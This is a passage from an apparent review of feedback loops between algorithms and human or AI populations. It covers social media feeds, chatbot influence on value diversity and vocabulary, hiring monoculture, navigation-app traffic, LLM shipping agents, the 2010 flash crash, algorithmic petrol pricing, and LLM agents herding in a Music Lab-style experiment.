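Much of the political difference between people's feeds comes from whom they follow. In chronological feeds on X, Gauthier and colleagues classed 5.4% of the political posts shown to Democrats as conservative, compared with 52.4% for Republicans and independents, a gap of 47 percentage points. The algorithm raised these shares to 9.3% and 54.2%, which narrowed the gap slightly to about 45 points, but it also promoted activists from each user's own side. Its earlier recommendations may also have led people to some of the accounts they follow.

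Polarisation in the United States began to grow decades before social media feeds existed, which also counts against feeds as its main cause. Boxell and colleagues found that between 1996 and 2012 polarisation grew most among the groups least likely to use the internet, and that other countries with social media show no common trend. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) estimated that cable news could account for a rise about as large as the one between 2000 and 2008. Feeds may have played a larger role since 2012, but this evidence makes them unlikely to explain most of the long-run rise.

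Experiments that remove people from a platform entirely have also had limited effects. Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for a month in 2018, and an index of political polarisation fell by 0.16 standard deviations. But about half of the fall came from a question about how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view, which measures the news they saw more than their attitudes. The two measures of affective polarisation did not change significantly.

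A more politically mixed feed does not reliably reduce polarisation. Piccardi and colleagues cite one field experiment in which more content from the other side reduced polarisation and another in which such content increased it. The tone of the content may therefore matter more than its political leaning.

### When only a few feeds change

All of these experiments are limited by changing the feeds of some users while everyone else's stay the same, and a larger sample of individual users would not remove this limitation. A participant with a chronological feed still reads posts by authors competing for likes under the algorithm, talks to friends who use it, and follows news that it may have influenced. Statisticians call it interference when one person's outcome depends on the treatment other people receive.

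A simple model shows how much difference this could make. Suppose that having a ranked feed raises a user's hostility towards the other party by 0.02 standard deviations, which is too little for the 2020 experiment to detect. Suppose also that people pick up hostility from one another:

rise in hostility = 0.02 (if her own feed is ranked) + *s* × average rise among the people she reads.

Here *s* is the spillover. If *s* is 0.5 and everyone has a ranked feed, everyone's hostility rises by 0.04, because 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.04. An experiment that switches off the ranking for one user lowers that user's hostility by only 0.02, because the other 0.02 comes from everyone else. If the platform switched it off for everyone, the full 0.04 would disappear.

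The table shows what different experiments would measure in this model. In the third column, the platform switches off ranking for a few whole communities, whose members get 80% of what they read from one another.

| Spillover *s* | Individual users switched | Whole communities switched | Effect on the full population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.033 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.071 | 0.20 |

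The experiment on individuals measures the same effect in every row, but the effect on the population differs by a factor of ten. Nobody has measured *s* for a real platform. It could also be negative, for instance if other people's anger puts some users off politics, and the effect on the population would then be smaller than the one measured in the experiment.

Ranking could affect a whole population even if switching one person's feed had no effect on that person. If ranking works mainly by rewarding authors for angry posts, readers will see those posts in either kind of feed. Switching one reader's feed would then change almost nothing, but removing the rewards might change what everyone reads.

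The trained model also stays much the same during such an experiment. A few thousand participants supply a tiny share of a platform's data, so the ranking system keeps learning mostly from users with unaltered feeds. If the platform changed everyone's feed, it would eventually retrain the system on different behaviour.

### Experiments on whole communities

Randomising whole communities would capture more of the spillover. The platform would divide its users into groups that mostly read one another, such as towns, language communities or clusters in the follower network, and change the feed for everyone in some of the groups. As the table shows, the experiment would still underestimate the full effect if people also read posts from outside their group.

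A two-stage design could measure the spillover. The platform would switch off ranking for 10% of users in some communities and 90% in others, then compare the users whose ranking stayed on. If *s* is 0.5 and users read only within their own community, hostility among these users would be 0.038 in the 10% communities and 0.022 in the 90% communities. Since all of these users still have ranked feeds, the difference must come from other people.

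To include the model's side of the feedback loop, the platform would also need to train a separate ranking model for each experimental arm, using only that arm's data. The experiment would have to run through several rounds of retraining and last long enough for users who post to notice which posts now get a response.

Community experiments are less precise than experiments on individuals with the same number of users. If the members of a community influence one another, 50 communities of 1,000 people give much less information than 50,000 independent people. Outside researchers would also struggle to run these experiments, because a browser extension reaches only the people who install it. They therefore depend largely on the platforms, which can change their algorithms during a study without telling anyone.

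### A year of chatbot conversations

Most chatbot users share the same underlying model, so the main concern has been homogenisation. Qiu and colleagues, whose lock-in model and simulations appeared earlier, looked for it in WildChat-1M, which contains 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The conversations took place over a year on a website that gave access to the models.

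The researchers removed 97,809 conversations that opened with the same text as many others. Most of the removed conversations probably came from automated programs. A language model listed the concepts in each remaining conversation, such as "climate change" or "prenatal checkup". A clustering program then arranged all 5.4 million concepts in a tree, with specific concepts at the ends of the branches and broad groups near the root. The main analysis used the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

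To measure diversity, Qiu and colleagues drew pairs of concepts from users' messages and found the smallest branch of the tree that contained both. The measure, which they call lineage diversity, is

diversity = 1 − log(average of tree size ÷ branch size) ÷ log(tree size).

In a tree of a million concepts, if every pair meets only at the root, the ratio and diversity are both 1. If every pair shares a branch of 1,000 concepts, the ratio is 1,000 and diversity is 0.5. If all the concepts are identical, diversity is 0.

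Because the formula averages the ratios before taking the logarithm, a few very similar concepts can have a large effect. Suppose that concepts are completely unrelated except for 10% that come from one branch of 1,000. Only 1% of pairs then consist of two concepts from that branch, but the average ratio is about 11 and diversity falls from 1 to 0.83. A news story that many people ask about in the same month could lower the measure without making anyone's thinking narrower in general.

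Qiu and colleagues then tested whether the trend changed abruptly on the dates when the website switched to a new version of a model. They used a regression kink design, which fits one curve to the data before a date and another to the data after it. The reasoning is that most other influences, such as the gradual spread of chatbots, would not change direction on exactly the day of a switch.

Value-laden diversity turned downwards after all three version changes with available data. The result was most consistent for GPT-4-0125-preview and GPT-3.5-turbo-0613. For GPT-3.5-turbo-0125, only two of six diversity measures fell significantly, and one rose, though not quite significantly.

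Over the whole year, value-laden diversity fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5-turbo. Among light users, diversity tended to be higher for those who had more conversations, while among the heaviest users it tended to fall with use. Qiu and colleagues suggest that newcomers discover more uses for a chatbot over time, and that people who find it unhelpful tend to stop using it.

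### Other explanations for the drops

A new chatbot version could attract people with narrower interests, which would lower overall diversity even if no individual user's diversity changed. Qiu and colleagues therefore followed individual heavy users and tested whether each person's diversity fell after version changes, controlling for time, language, conversation length and other factors. The estimated effect was negative on all six measures but statistically significant on only two. On the main measure, based on 181 users, a result at least this strong would occur by chance 7% of the time if version changes had no effect. A change in the mix of users may therefore explain part of the drops in diversity, but probably not all of them.

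People may move work from one model to another when a version changes. Qiu and colleagues suggest users may have shifted specialised tasks between GPT-4 and the cheaper GPT-3.5-turbo, which could help explain the opposite trends over the year. They doubt this accounts for the large difference in value-laden concepts. Automated use could also matter, since the evidence for a decline became stronger when they restored the suspected automated conversations.

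A new version may write longer answers, refuse more requests or handle some tasks better, and users may change their questions in response. The chatbot would then be affecting its users, even if the new version had learned nothing from them. Qiu and colleagues interpret the drops as a sign of a feedback loop because developers train new versions on newer human data. They did not observe that training data, and OpenAI may not have used these particular conversations. A break on the release date is therefore as consistent with one-way influence as with a loop.

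The measure also doesn't record which side people take on a topic. A user who defends abortion rights and one who opposes them would both contribute the concept "abortion", so a population could become polarised while its concepts stayed the same. The study provides tentative evidence that the range of topics narrowed, but little evidence about whether people's beliefs converged.

Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and propose randomised trials. A chatbot company could keep some users on the old version after a release, which would remove the timing problem. To isolate the feedback loop, it would also need two new versions that differ only in whether their training included recent users' conversations.

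### Chatbot words in human language

Researchers can also trace a chatbot's influence through vocabulary, because some words are much more common in its output than they used to be in human writing. *Empirical evidence of large language model's influence on human spoken communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), which Qiu and colleagues cite, reports that speakers in recorded academic talks used words typical of ChatGPT, such as "delve", more often after its release.

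Speech is better evidence than text that chatbots are changing people's own vocabulary, because speakers usually choose their words themselves, while a paper full of words that chatbots favour may simply contain passages a chatbot wrote. Some speakers, though, read from scripts that a chatbot helped to write. People could also pick up a word from colleagues or articles without ever using a chatbot, and experiments on single users miss this kind of spillover.

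Evidence from written language suggests that people can also resist AI influence. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, found that "delve" became less common in the abstracts of scientific papers soon after commentators identified it as a sign of ChatGPT use in early 2024. Less conspicuous words that ChatGPT favours, such as "significant", kept spreading. This looks like negative feedback limited to the words people notice, though authors may only have edited the chatbot's drafts more carefully.

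None of these studies shows that people's changed language affects the models in turn. That would require evidence that the changed language entered a later model's training data and made that model use the words more than it otherwise would have. Researchers have shown that models deteriorate when trained repeatedly on text that models produced, but that research doesn't involve changes in how people speak or write. A more direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one on transcripts of human speech from before ChatGPT's release and one on transcripts from after it, and compare their vocabulary.

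## Shared algorithms in hiring, road traffic and markets

Employers, drivers and traders compete for things in limited supply. A firm that hires a candidate or a driver who takes a road leaves less for everyone else, so they can end up worse off when many of them make the same choice. Relying on the same algorithm is enough to make their choices alike, even without a feedback loop. Two firms that buy the same screening software will tend to favour the same applicants, even if neither knows what the other has done.

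### The cost of identical errors

Suppose three reviewers assess an application, each is wrong 10% of the time, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong in 0.1% of cases (0.1³) and exactly two are wrong in 2.7% (3 × 0.1² × 0.9), so the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If the reviewers are three copies of one model that always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, the same as a single reviewer.

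Most real groups fall somewhere in between. If the reviewers all rely on one shared answer in half the cases and judge independently in the other half, the majority is wrong 6.4% of the time.

### Why a more accurate algorithm can worsen hiring

A more accurate algorithm does not always make up for this lost redundancy. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that an algorithm can be more accurate than any firm's own judgement and still lower the total quality of the people hired. In their model, firms take turns in a random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can use its own evaluator's ranking, which is independent of other firms' rankings, or a more accurate algorithmic ranking, which is the same for every firm that uses it.

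One of their cases has three firms and four candidates, whose qualities are drawn at random between 0 and 1. From best to worst, the candidates' qualities average 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The Mallows model, a standard formula, gives the probability of each possible ranking. Each pair of candidates in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by 2 for the algorithm and by 1.75 for a human evaluator. The table gives the expected quality of each hire under this model.

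| | All firms use the algorithm | Each firm uses its own evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| First hire | 0.653 | 0.629 |
| Second hire | 0.552 | 0.561 |
| Third hire | 0.448 | 0.467 |
| Average | 0.551 | 0.552 |

When three firms hire in turn using the same algorithm, it makes the first hire better but the other two worse. If the algorithm underrates a strong candidate, all three firms pass over her for the same reason, whereas a separate evaluator might rate her higher.

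No firm gains by abandoning the algorithm alone. A firm that went back to its own evaluator while the others kept the algorithm would average 0.546 by the same formula. Every firm therefore adopts it, and all end up slightly worse off than if none had. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows everyone down because each driver has a reason to take it.

The loss in this case is tiny. In another of their examples, with two firms and three candidates, it is about 4%. They prove that for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that causes such a loss, provided that two conditions hold:

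- When two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice in either ranking is better on average than the second.
- A firm that hires second does better if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking.

The Mallows model always meets these conditions, but other models of ranking errors may not. Under the Plackett-Luce model, a common alternative, sharing a ranking makes no difference. The loss also disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough. The result shows that monoculture can be harmful in ordinary conditions, but not how often it is.

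In this model, the firms affect one another because each removes a candidate from the pool, but these removals never feed back into the algorithm's ranking.

### The same people rejected everywhere

Monoculture can also harm applicants. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) studied cases where every decision-maker fails the same person, which it calls systemic failure. It measures this by dividing the share of people whom everyone fails by the share expected if failures were independent. Suppose the three reviewers above work for three different firms, and each wrongly turns away 10% of applicants. If their errors are independent, all three wrongly turn away 0.1% of applicants. If they use the same model, all three wrongly turn away the same 10%, and the ratio is 100.

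Bommasani and colleagues tested whether sharing components between systems raises the ratio. In three fairness data sets, training on shared data reliably raised it, generally more for individuals than for racial groups. Building systems on the same foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed effects. Systems were more alike when developers added a simple classifier to an unchanged model than when they retrained the model.

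These tests used benchmark data, so they don't show how many job applicants suffer systemic failure. Bommasani and colleagues note that one vendor of hiring software, HireVue, reported having 700 client companies in 2021, but a vendor may customise its software for each client. Human recruiters can also reject the same people because of shared prejudices, though some are more biased than others. One study that Bommasani and colleagues cite found that 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in decisions about whom to interview.

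### Whether monoculture excludes more people

Raghavan later defended monoculture, with Hedden, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026). They argue that a shared algorithm doesn't leave more people without work if the number of jobs is fixed. With 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people miss out whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. A candidate whom the first firm rejects may be the next firm's top choice, because the first firm's hire is no longer available.

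A shared algorithm can still change who misses out. If every available algorithm ranks all members of one group or another at the bottom, a shared algorithm is certain to exclude a group, whereas a mixture might not. If no algorithm is that biased, a shared one cannot exclude a whole group, but a mixture still could through an unlucky combination of rankings. Hedden and Raghavan see no general reason to think either situation more realistic.

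Hedden and Raghavan's argument is about jobs, whereas Bommasani and colleagues' main example is about interviews, and the number of people who get an interview isn't fixed. If three firms each interview ten people, the same ten applicants could get all 30 interviews under a shared ranking, while as many as 30 applicants could get one under separate rankings. Hedden and Raghavan accept that an interview can provide practice or encouragement, but think it has little value to someone who doesn't get the job. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether being considered matters in itself.

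They also find that monoculture has mixed effects on applicants' control over their prospects. A single algorithm gives applicants only one system to manipulate. When firms use different algorithms, applicants gain more from sending many applications, which favours people with time and money.

Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously as an objection, because separate evaluators together know more than one algorithm of similar quality. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, separate evaluators hired better people than an ordinary shared algorithm did, but a shared algorithm that averaged all the evaluators' estimates did best. Averaging answers the objection only if someone can collect all those estimates, which may be impractical. The simulations also assume that separate evaluators make independent errors. This exaggerates their advantage, since people share biases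 and algorithms often share training data.

The objection they find most compelling involves a feedback loop. A hiring platform might rank candidates by how recruiters have responded to them. If the first few recruiters happen to scroll past a good candidate, the platform shows her less often and so gathers little evidence that could correct its mistake. If each platform had a 20% chance of wrongly dropping her, the chance that three independent platforms would all do so would be only 0.8%, compared with 20% for a single shared platform.

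Hedden and Raghavan prove a version of this for people who repeatedly choose between two options and always take the one that looks better so far. Over a long enough period, people in several separate groups are more likely than people who share all their information to produce the evidence that identifies the better option. The advantage shrinks if the platform deliberately experiments or some users ignore its ranking. Competition for candidates also forces some experimentation, because firms that miss their first choice must try someone else. In simulations of repeated hiring, separate evaluators still outperformed an ordinary shared algorithm, but pooling their initial information led to better hires.

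### Two roads and late information

In the first section's example of two equally good roads, one road had 100 drivers more than an even split, and the swings that followed died away or grew depending on how strongly drivers responded. Let *k* be the size of the new excess on the other road divided by the size of the old one (so −*k* is 1 + *g* in the feedback rule). At *k* = 0.5 the excess goes to −50 and then 25, as before, but at *k* = 1.2 it goes to −120 and then 144, and the swings keep growing. The drivers overshoot because many of them respond to the same report before it reflects what the others are doing.

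Giving advice to fewer drivers can steady the traffic. At *k* = 1.2, 220 drivers leave the busier road in the first round. If only three quarters of them receive the advice, 165 leave, and the excess goes to −65 after that round and 42 after the next.

*Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion* (Krall, Burg and colleagues, 2021) models this process in continuous time. Cars enter at a constant rate, each road slows down as it fills, and drivers favour the road with the shorter reported travel time. The reports arrive after a fixed delay. If the delay is short, an initial imbalance causes swings in traffic between the roads that fade over time. Beyond a critical delay, the swings grow until one road holds so many cars that fewer leave than enter. Drivers then turn to the other road, which also jams. The same volume of traffic would flow freely if the reports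 were current.

They found that reporting travel times averaged over a longer period can prevent the jam, because drivers no longer react to brief peaks. But when information is almost current, averaging makes it older and can cause congestion. Withholding information from some drivers can also help, even though each driver might want it. Krall and colleagues found similar results in a simulated grid of streets.

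Other simulations also produced oscillations. *Realizing Wardrop Equilibria with Real-Time Traffic Information* (2009) modelled a freeway with a stalled car in one lane and a bypass around it. Once congestion pushed drivers onto the bypass, traffic always oscillated if drivers chose routes by reported travel times. Each swing lasted about 1,000 seconds, mainly because the queue near the stalled car took time to clear. In *Using microsimulation feedback for trip adaptation for realistic traffic in Dallas*, trips alternated between two routes from one run of the simulation to the next, and re-routing a smaller share of trips in each run remedied this.

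On real roads, a navigation service's advice affects which routes drivers take, and the resulting traffic affects the advice it gives next. The two-road models show when this feedback could become unstable, but a city has many routes, and some drivers ignore advice.

### Navigation apps at different adoption rates

In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) simulated morning traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome. They obtained routes from six services, including Google Maps, Bing Maps and three versions of TomTom. For each service, they raised the share of drivers who followed its advice from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, and ran the simulation ten times at each step. The other drivers took roughly the fastest route, with random errors to represent imperfect knowledge.

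The table shows the results in heavy traffic. All changes are relative to a city where nobody follows the advice.

| | Fall in number of road segments used, at full adoption | Adoption rate with the lowest CO₂ emissions | Emissions at full adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florence | 12–14% | 70–80% | Lower, but the benefit is past its peak |
| Milan | 4–7% | 100% for Google Maps and TomTom, 60–70% for Mapbox and Bing Maps | 19–22% lower with Google Maps and TomTom |
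| Rome | 10–14% | 20–70%, depending on the service | 0.5–9.1% higher with four of the six services |

When few drivers used navigation services, the number of roads in use rose by about 1% at most, but it fell once adoption passed a threshold of between 25% and 50%. Whether this increased emissions depended on which roads received the extra traffic. In Milan, the services sent drivers onto major roads that had been lightly used, while in Rome they sent drivers onto roads that were already busy.

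A service that recommended fuel-saving routes produced similar trends. A route that saves fuel for one driver may stop saving fuel when thousands of others take it.

Cornacchia and colleagues requested routes for future dates, so the services relied on typical traffic instead of current conditions. The simulated cars slowed one another down, but the feedback loop was incomplete because this congestion never changed the advice. The study therefore shows the effect of many drivers relying on similar advice. With live information, a service might send drivers away from the crowded roads, or make them switch back and forth between routes as in the two-road model.

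An earlier simulation had more favourable results. *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (2021) found that drivers in Salt Lake City who followed the app saved 6.5% of their travel time and 1.7% of their emissions. It used traffic data from the Covid-19 pandemic, when congestion was light, and predicted larger benefits on busier roads. The results for Rome suggest that these larger benefits may not appear when many drivers use the app. But the Salt Lake City figures cover only the drivers who followed the app, whereas those for the Italian cities are averages over all vehicles.

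Coordinated advice could reduce the crowding. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a simulation in which routes close to the best arrangement for all drivers cut the time lost in congestion by up to 30%. But such an arrangement can require some drivers to take a slower route for the benefit of others, and Cornacchia and colleagues point out that a navigation service can't make them comply.

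All of these results come from simulations. To measure the effect in a real city, researchers would need to vary the share of drivers who use an app while keeping demand for travel about the same.

### AI shippers that agree on the first day

In a market, prices and capacity limits can break up initial agreement. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, simulated a freight market in which 50 AI agents running on commercial language models each had to ship one load per day for 30 days. In the default version, each agent saw the prices, customer ratings and capacities of 20 carriers and ranked its top three. If its first choice was full, the load went to the second, or to the third if the second was also full.

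On the first day, the three most popular carriers received 79% of first choices on average. The agents had no past transactions to learn from and couldn't see one another's choices, so this agreement did not come from feedback. When Ezaki and colleagues gave the same set of carriers to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all three favoured the same carrier.

Feedback then reduced the agreement. The favourite could carry only a small part of the demand, so its excess loads went to other carriers. Its price also rose, which made agents look elsewhere. Carriers that had started with no reviews received work and earned ratings. By the end of the month, the top three carriers' share of recent first choices had fallen to 42%, compared with 18% if agents had chosen at random. The correction raised the average price shippers paid per unit from 0.53 to 0.96.

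Ezaki and colleagues conclude that capacity limits spread demand across carriers and prices determine how fast it spreads. In the default version, a carrier's price changes each day by 10% of the gap between demand and capacity, measured relative to capacity. When the researchers lowered this rate to 5% or 2%, the favourite carrier lost customers more slowly but ended with about the same share, 15–17%.

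Prices could still move a lot at the 2% rate. A favourite that attracted 37 loads, averaging 16 tons each, would face demand for 592 tons. With a capacity of 70 tons, the largest in the simulation, it would raise its price by about 15% in one day. The test therefore doesn't show what capacity limits would do on their own. Isolating their effect would require a run with fixed prices.

Ezaki and colleagues found no detectable difference in concentration between live ratings, frozen ratings and the carriers' true reliability. Under all three, choices spread out in some markets and stayed concentrated in others, where the top three carriers held over 60% of recent choices. However, the test could have missed differences smaller than about ten percentage points. Reliability also had no effect on whether a load arrived, so agents lost nothing by ignoring it. Ratings might matter more in a market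 where unreliable carriers lose goods.

The information the platform displayed had a larger effect. With GPT and Gemini, concentration rose sharply when agents saw 15 carriers instead of ten, partly because longer lists made it more likely that every agent saw the same favourite. With Claude, concentration stayed low at every list length. Showing each carrier's remaining capacity let agents avoid full carriers. In the comparison runs, this reduced the top three's final share from 46% to 29% and roughly doubled the shippers' surplus, the value of the service minus its cost. Mixing models from the three companies had no clear effect, perhaps because they shared a favourite.

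This feedback loop involved only AI agents and the market's rules, with no people. The agents also had nearly identical instructions, differing only in priorities such as cost or reliability. Ezaki and colleagues therefore treat the first-day agreement as an upper limit on how much separately designed agents would agree.

### Trading algorithms and the flash crash

US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour during the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the first section's example of selling that leads to more selling. In a joint report that year, the US Securities and Exchange Commission and Commodity Futures Trading Commission traced the start of the crash to a large sale of stock index futures, which are contracts whose value follows the stock market.

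A fund used an automated program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program's target was to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. This rule could create a feedback loop. If other traders exchanged 100,000 contracts in a minute, the target for the next minute would be 9,000. If those traders then began passing contracts back and forth and the volume doubled, the target would rise to 18,000, even though the number of people who wanted to keep the contracts had not grown.

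The regulators' explanation, in outline, is that high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and then resold them, often to one another. This trading made the market look busier than it was, and the selling program sped up. Futures stopped falling after the exchange paused trading for five seconds.

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) compared how high-frequency traders behaved on the day of the crash with how they behaved on the three days before. They found that these traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. An earlier version of the study concluded that the traders had not triggered the crash but had made the swings worse by how they responded to the selling. Tsvetkova and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their review.

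Tsvetkova and colleagues report that high-frequency trading generally reduces short-term volatility, but that its algorithms use less varied strategies than human traders and respond similarly to the same public information. Programs that steady prices on an ordinary day can therefore amplify a fall when one seller is large enough, so the crash doesn't require a faulty or unusual algorithm.

The fund's staff chose to make the sale and to use a rule that ignored price. Trading programs then carried out the fastest part of the feedback. As prices fell, automated systems at many firms paused, and staff had to decide whether to resume trading. A later section covers experiments in which AI traders interact without such human decisions.

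### Pricing software at petrol stations

In retail markets, algorithms can keep prices high without visible instability. Suppose two petrol stations each sell 1,000 litres a day at a margin of 10 cents a litre, earning €100 each. If one cuts its margin to 8 cents and takes 500 litres of daily sales from its rival, it earns €120. But if the rival's software matches the cut at once, customers stay where they are and both stations earn €80. A station that expects an immediate match has little reason to cut its price, even if nobody has agreed to keep prices high.

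Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for such an effect in Germany, where pricing software became widely available to petrol stations in 2017. They had detailed price records but no list of the stations that used the software, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it responded to rivals.

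Margins rose after adoption only at stations with nearby competitors. In markets with two stations, they rose only when both adopted the software, by 28% according to a 2020 version of the study. This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. If it had only helped each station judge demand better, margins would probably have risen at stations without competitors too. The increase also took about a year to appear, which is consistent with algorithms or managers gradually learning how a rival responds.

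The evidence has some weaknesses. Some stations that appear to have adopted the software may have changed their pricing for another reason. Stations that expected higher margins may have been more likely to adopt it. To reduce the second problem, Assad and colleagues predicted each station's adoption from adoption across its brand, which depends partly on decisions at headquarters. This works only if those decisions didn't affect local margins in any other way.

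The study also couldn't observe the algorithms. Two stations with software from the same supplier might set similar prices because they share a method, because each responds to the other, or both. Tsvetkova and colleagues cite simulations in which pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high without communicating, so it is at least possible that the stations respond to each other. If both stations use the software, the programs can react to each other's prices, although managers choose the software and its settings. If only one does, the feedback still depends on how quickly a person at the other station responds.

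## Populations of AI agents compared with human populations

Pricing and trading programs follow narrow rules, which makes them hard to compare with people. Language-model agents can read the same instructions as human participants, so researchers have repeated classic group experiments with AI agents in place of people. The agents followed the crowd more than people did when recommending songs, but less when trading a financial asset.

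### The Music Lab experiment

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, built a website where more than 14,000 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. They assigned each visitor to one of nine separate copies of the site, called worlds. In the independent world, visitors saw nothing about other people's choices. In the eight social influence worlds, they saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song.

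The researchers ran the experiment twice. The first time, the influence worlds showed download counts but arranged the songs at random in a grid. The second time, they listed the songs in order of downloads, which also made popular songs easier to find. Later researchers call these conditions weak and strong influence.

Downloads in the independent world give an estimate of each song's intrinsic appeal. Hits differed among the eight influence worlds, so popularity did not depend only on appeal. Success in these worlds was also more unequal than in the independent world and harder to predict, especially when the site listed songs by popularity. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown", which ranked 26th in the independent world, first in one influence world and 40th in another.

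A song's appeal still limited the effect of early luck. In a follow-up, Salganik and Watts (2008) reversed the true download counts so that the least popular songs appeared the most popular. For most songs the false popularity became real, but the best songs recovered in the long run.

### Thirteen populations of AI agents

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated this design with agents running on 13 language models. They generated 48 new songs so that the models could not have encountered them in training, and gave the agents only titles and lyrics. Each agent had a persona with an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres. The agent saw the 48 titles, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend. Each recommendation raised the song's count before the next agent's turn.

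For each model, the researchers ran one independent world of 1,440 agents and 16 worlds of 720 agents each, eight with weak influence and eight with strong influence. Across all models there were 168,480 agents, although each was only a pair of prompts with a persona.

They used two main measures. Divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far an influence world is from the independent world. For each song, it takes the logarithm of the song's share of recommendations in the influence world divided by its share in the independent world. It then averages these values, weighting each song by its share in the influence world. Unpredictability is the difference in a song's share between two influence worlds, averaged over all songs and all pairs of influence worlds.

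Suppose four songs each have a 25% share in the independent world. In influence world A, one song gets 70% and the others get 10% each, so divergence is 0.45. If the same song gets 70% in world B, divergence is also 0.45 there, but unpredictability is zero, and the counts may only have exaggerated a taste the agents share. If a different song gets 70% in world B, two songs' shares differ by 60 percentage points between the worlds, and unpredictability is 0.30. In that case, early chance has influenced which song won.

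### How strongly the agents herded

Agents' average divergence was about nine times the human level under weak influence, when the list was in random order, and about four times under strong influence, when it was sorted. The ratio fell because people reacted more strongly to the sorting. Sorting raised agents' average divergence by about 65%, while human divergence, calculated from the two ratios, more than tripled. When the order was random, people chose mostly from near the top of the list, while most models chose about equally from all positions. People therefore probably responded partly to position in the sorted list, so weak influence is the better test of how each group responds to the counts themselves.

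The ninefold figure may still overstate the difference between agents and people. Even in the independent world, agents' recommendations were more concentrated than people's downloads, with a Gini coefficient of 0.45 compared with 0.19, so more of the agents' songs started with almost no recommendations. Divergence gives a large weight to such songs when they become popular. A song whose share rises from 0.1% to 20% adds 1.06 to the total, while one that rises from 2% to 20% adds only 0.46. The same amount of herding could therefore produce a higher figure among agents.

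The gap in unpredictability is smaller. Worlds of the eight models that answer directly were on average more than twice as unpredictable as the human ones. Worlds of the five reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, were only slightly more unpredictable than the human ones on average, and for three of these models they were slightly less unpredictable under strong influence. Across all 13 models, unpredictability under strong influence was 0.024. At that level, 57% of the recommendations in one world would have to go to different songs for it to match another, compared with 7% for two random halves of an independent world.

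Hashemi and colleagues also tested how well the first 30 participants' choices in a world predicted later choices there, and compared this with how well the songs' appeal predicted the results. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Population | Influence | Early choices and later choices | Appeal and popularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Weak | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| People | Strong | 0.72 | 0.56 |
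| Reasoning models | Weak | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Reasoning models | Strong | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Other models | Weak | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| Other models | Strong | 0.93 | 0.34 |

When people saw only the counts, appeal predicted popularity much better than early choices did. Among agents, early choices were the better predictor for 12 of the 13 models under weak influence and for all 13 under strong influence. With Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later choices almost perfectly under strong influence (0.998), and appeal hardly mattered (0.118).

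### Whether a herd corrects itself

Self-correction occurs when collective choices move back towards what people or agents would have chosen independently. To measure it, Hashemi and colleagues split the choices in each influence world into an earlier and a later half and compared each half with the independent ranking. Among people, the later half was closer to the independent ranking in 15 of 16 worlds. The average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence. Among agents, some worlds moved closer and others further away, and the average change under strong influence was near zero.

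A simple copying model shows why a herd might correct itself too slowly for this test to detect. Each newcomer copies a randomly chosen earlier recommendation with probability *w* and otherwise follows their own taste. After *n* recommendations, the effect of an early accident is proportional to *n* raised to the power −(1 − *w*). Between the 30th and the 720th recommendation, the effect falls to 20% of its earlier size if *w* is 0.5, but only to 73% if *w* is 0.9. In the second case, the effect fades as slowly as the error in Hardt's example of developers who never discard old data. In this model the population always corrects itself eventually, but an observer who stopped after 720 choices could easily conclude that it never would. Hashemi and colleagues accept that their agents might have corrected themselves in a longer run.

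A lack of correction is also less worrying when a population's choices under influence stay close to its independent ones. Under strong influence, GPT-5's recommendations correlated at 0.82 with its independent choices, compared with 0.56 for people. GPT-5 therefore had less to correct than people did, whereas Gemma 3 4B had much more.

### Capability and the limits of the comparison

More capable models herded less. Under strong influence, the rank correlation between a model's score on a general intelligence index and its divergence was −0.85. Under weak influence it was −0.55, which was just short of statistical significance. These correlations don't show that capability was the cause, since the models also differ in size, training and use of reasoning.

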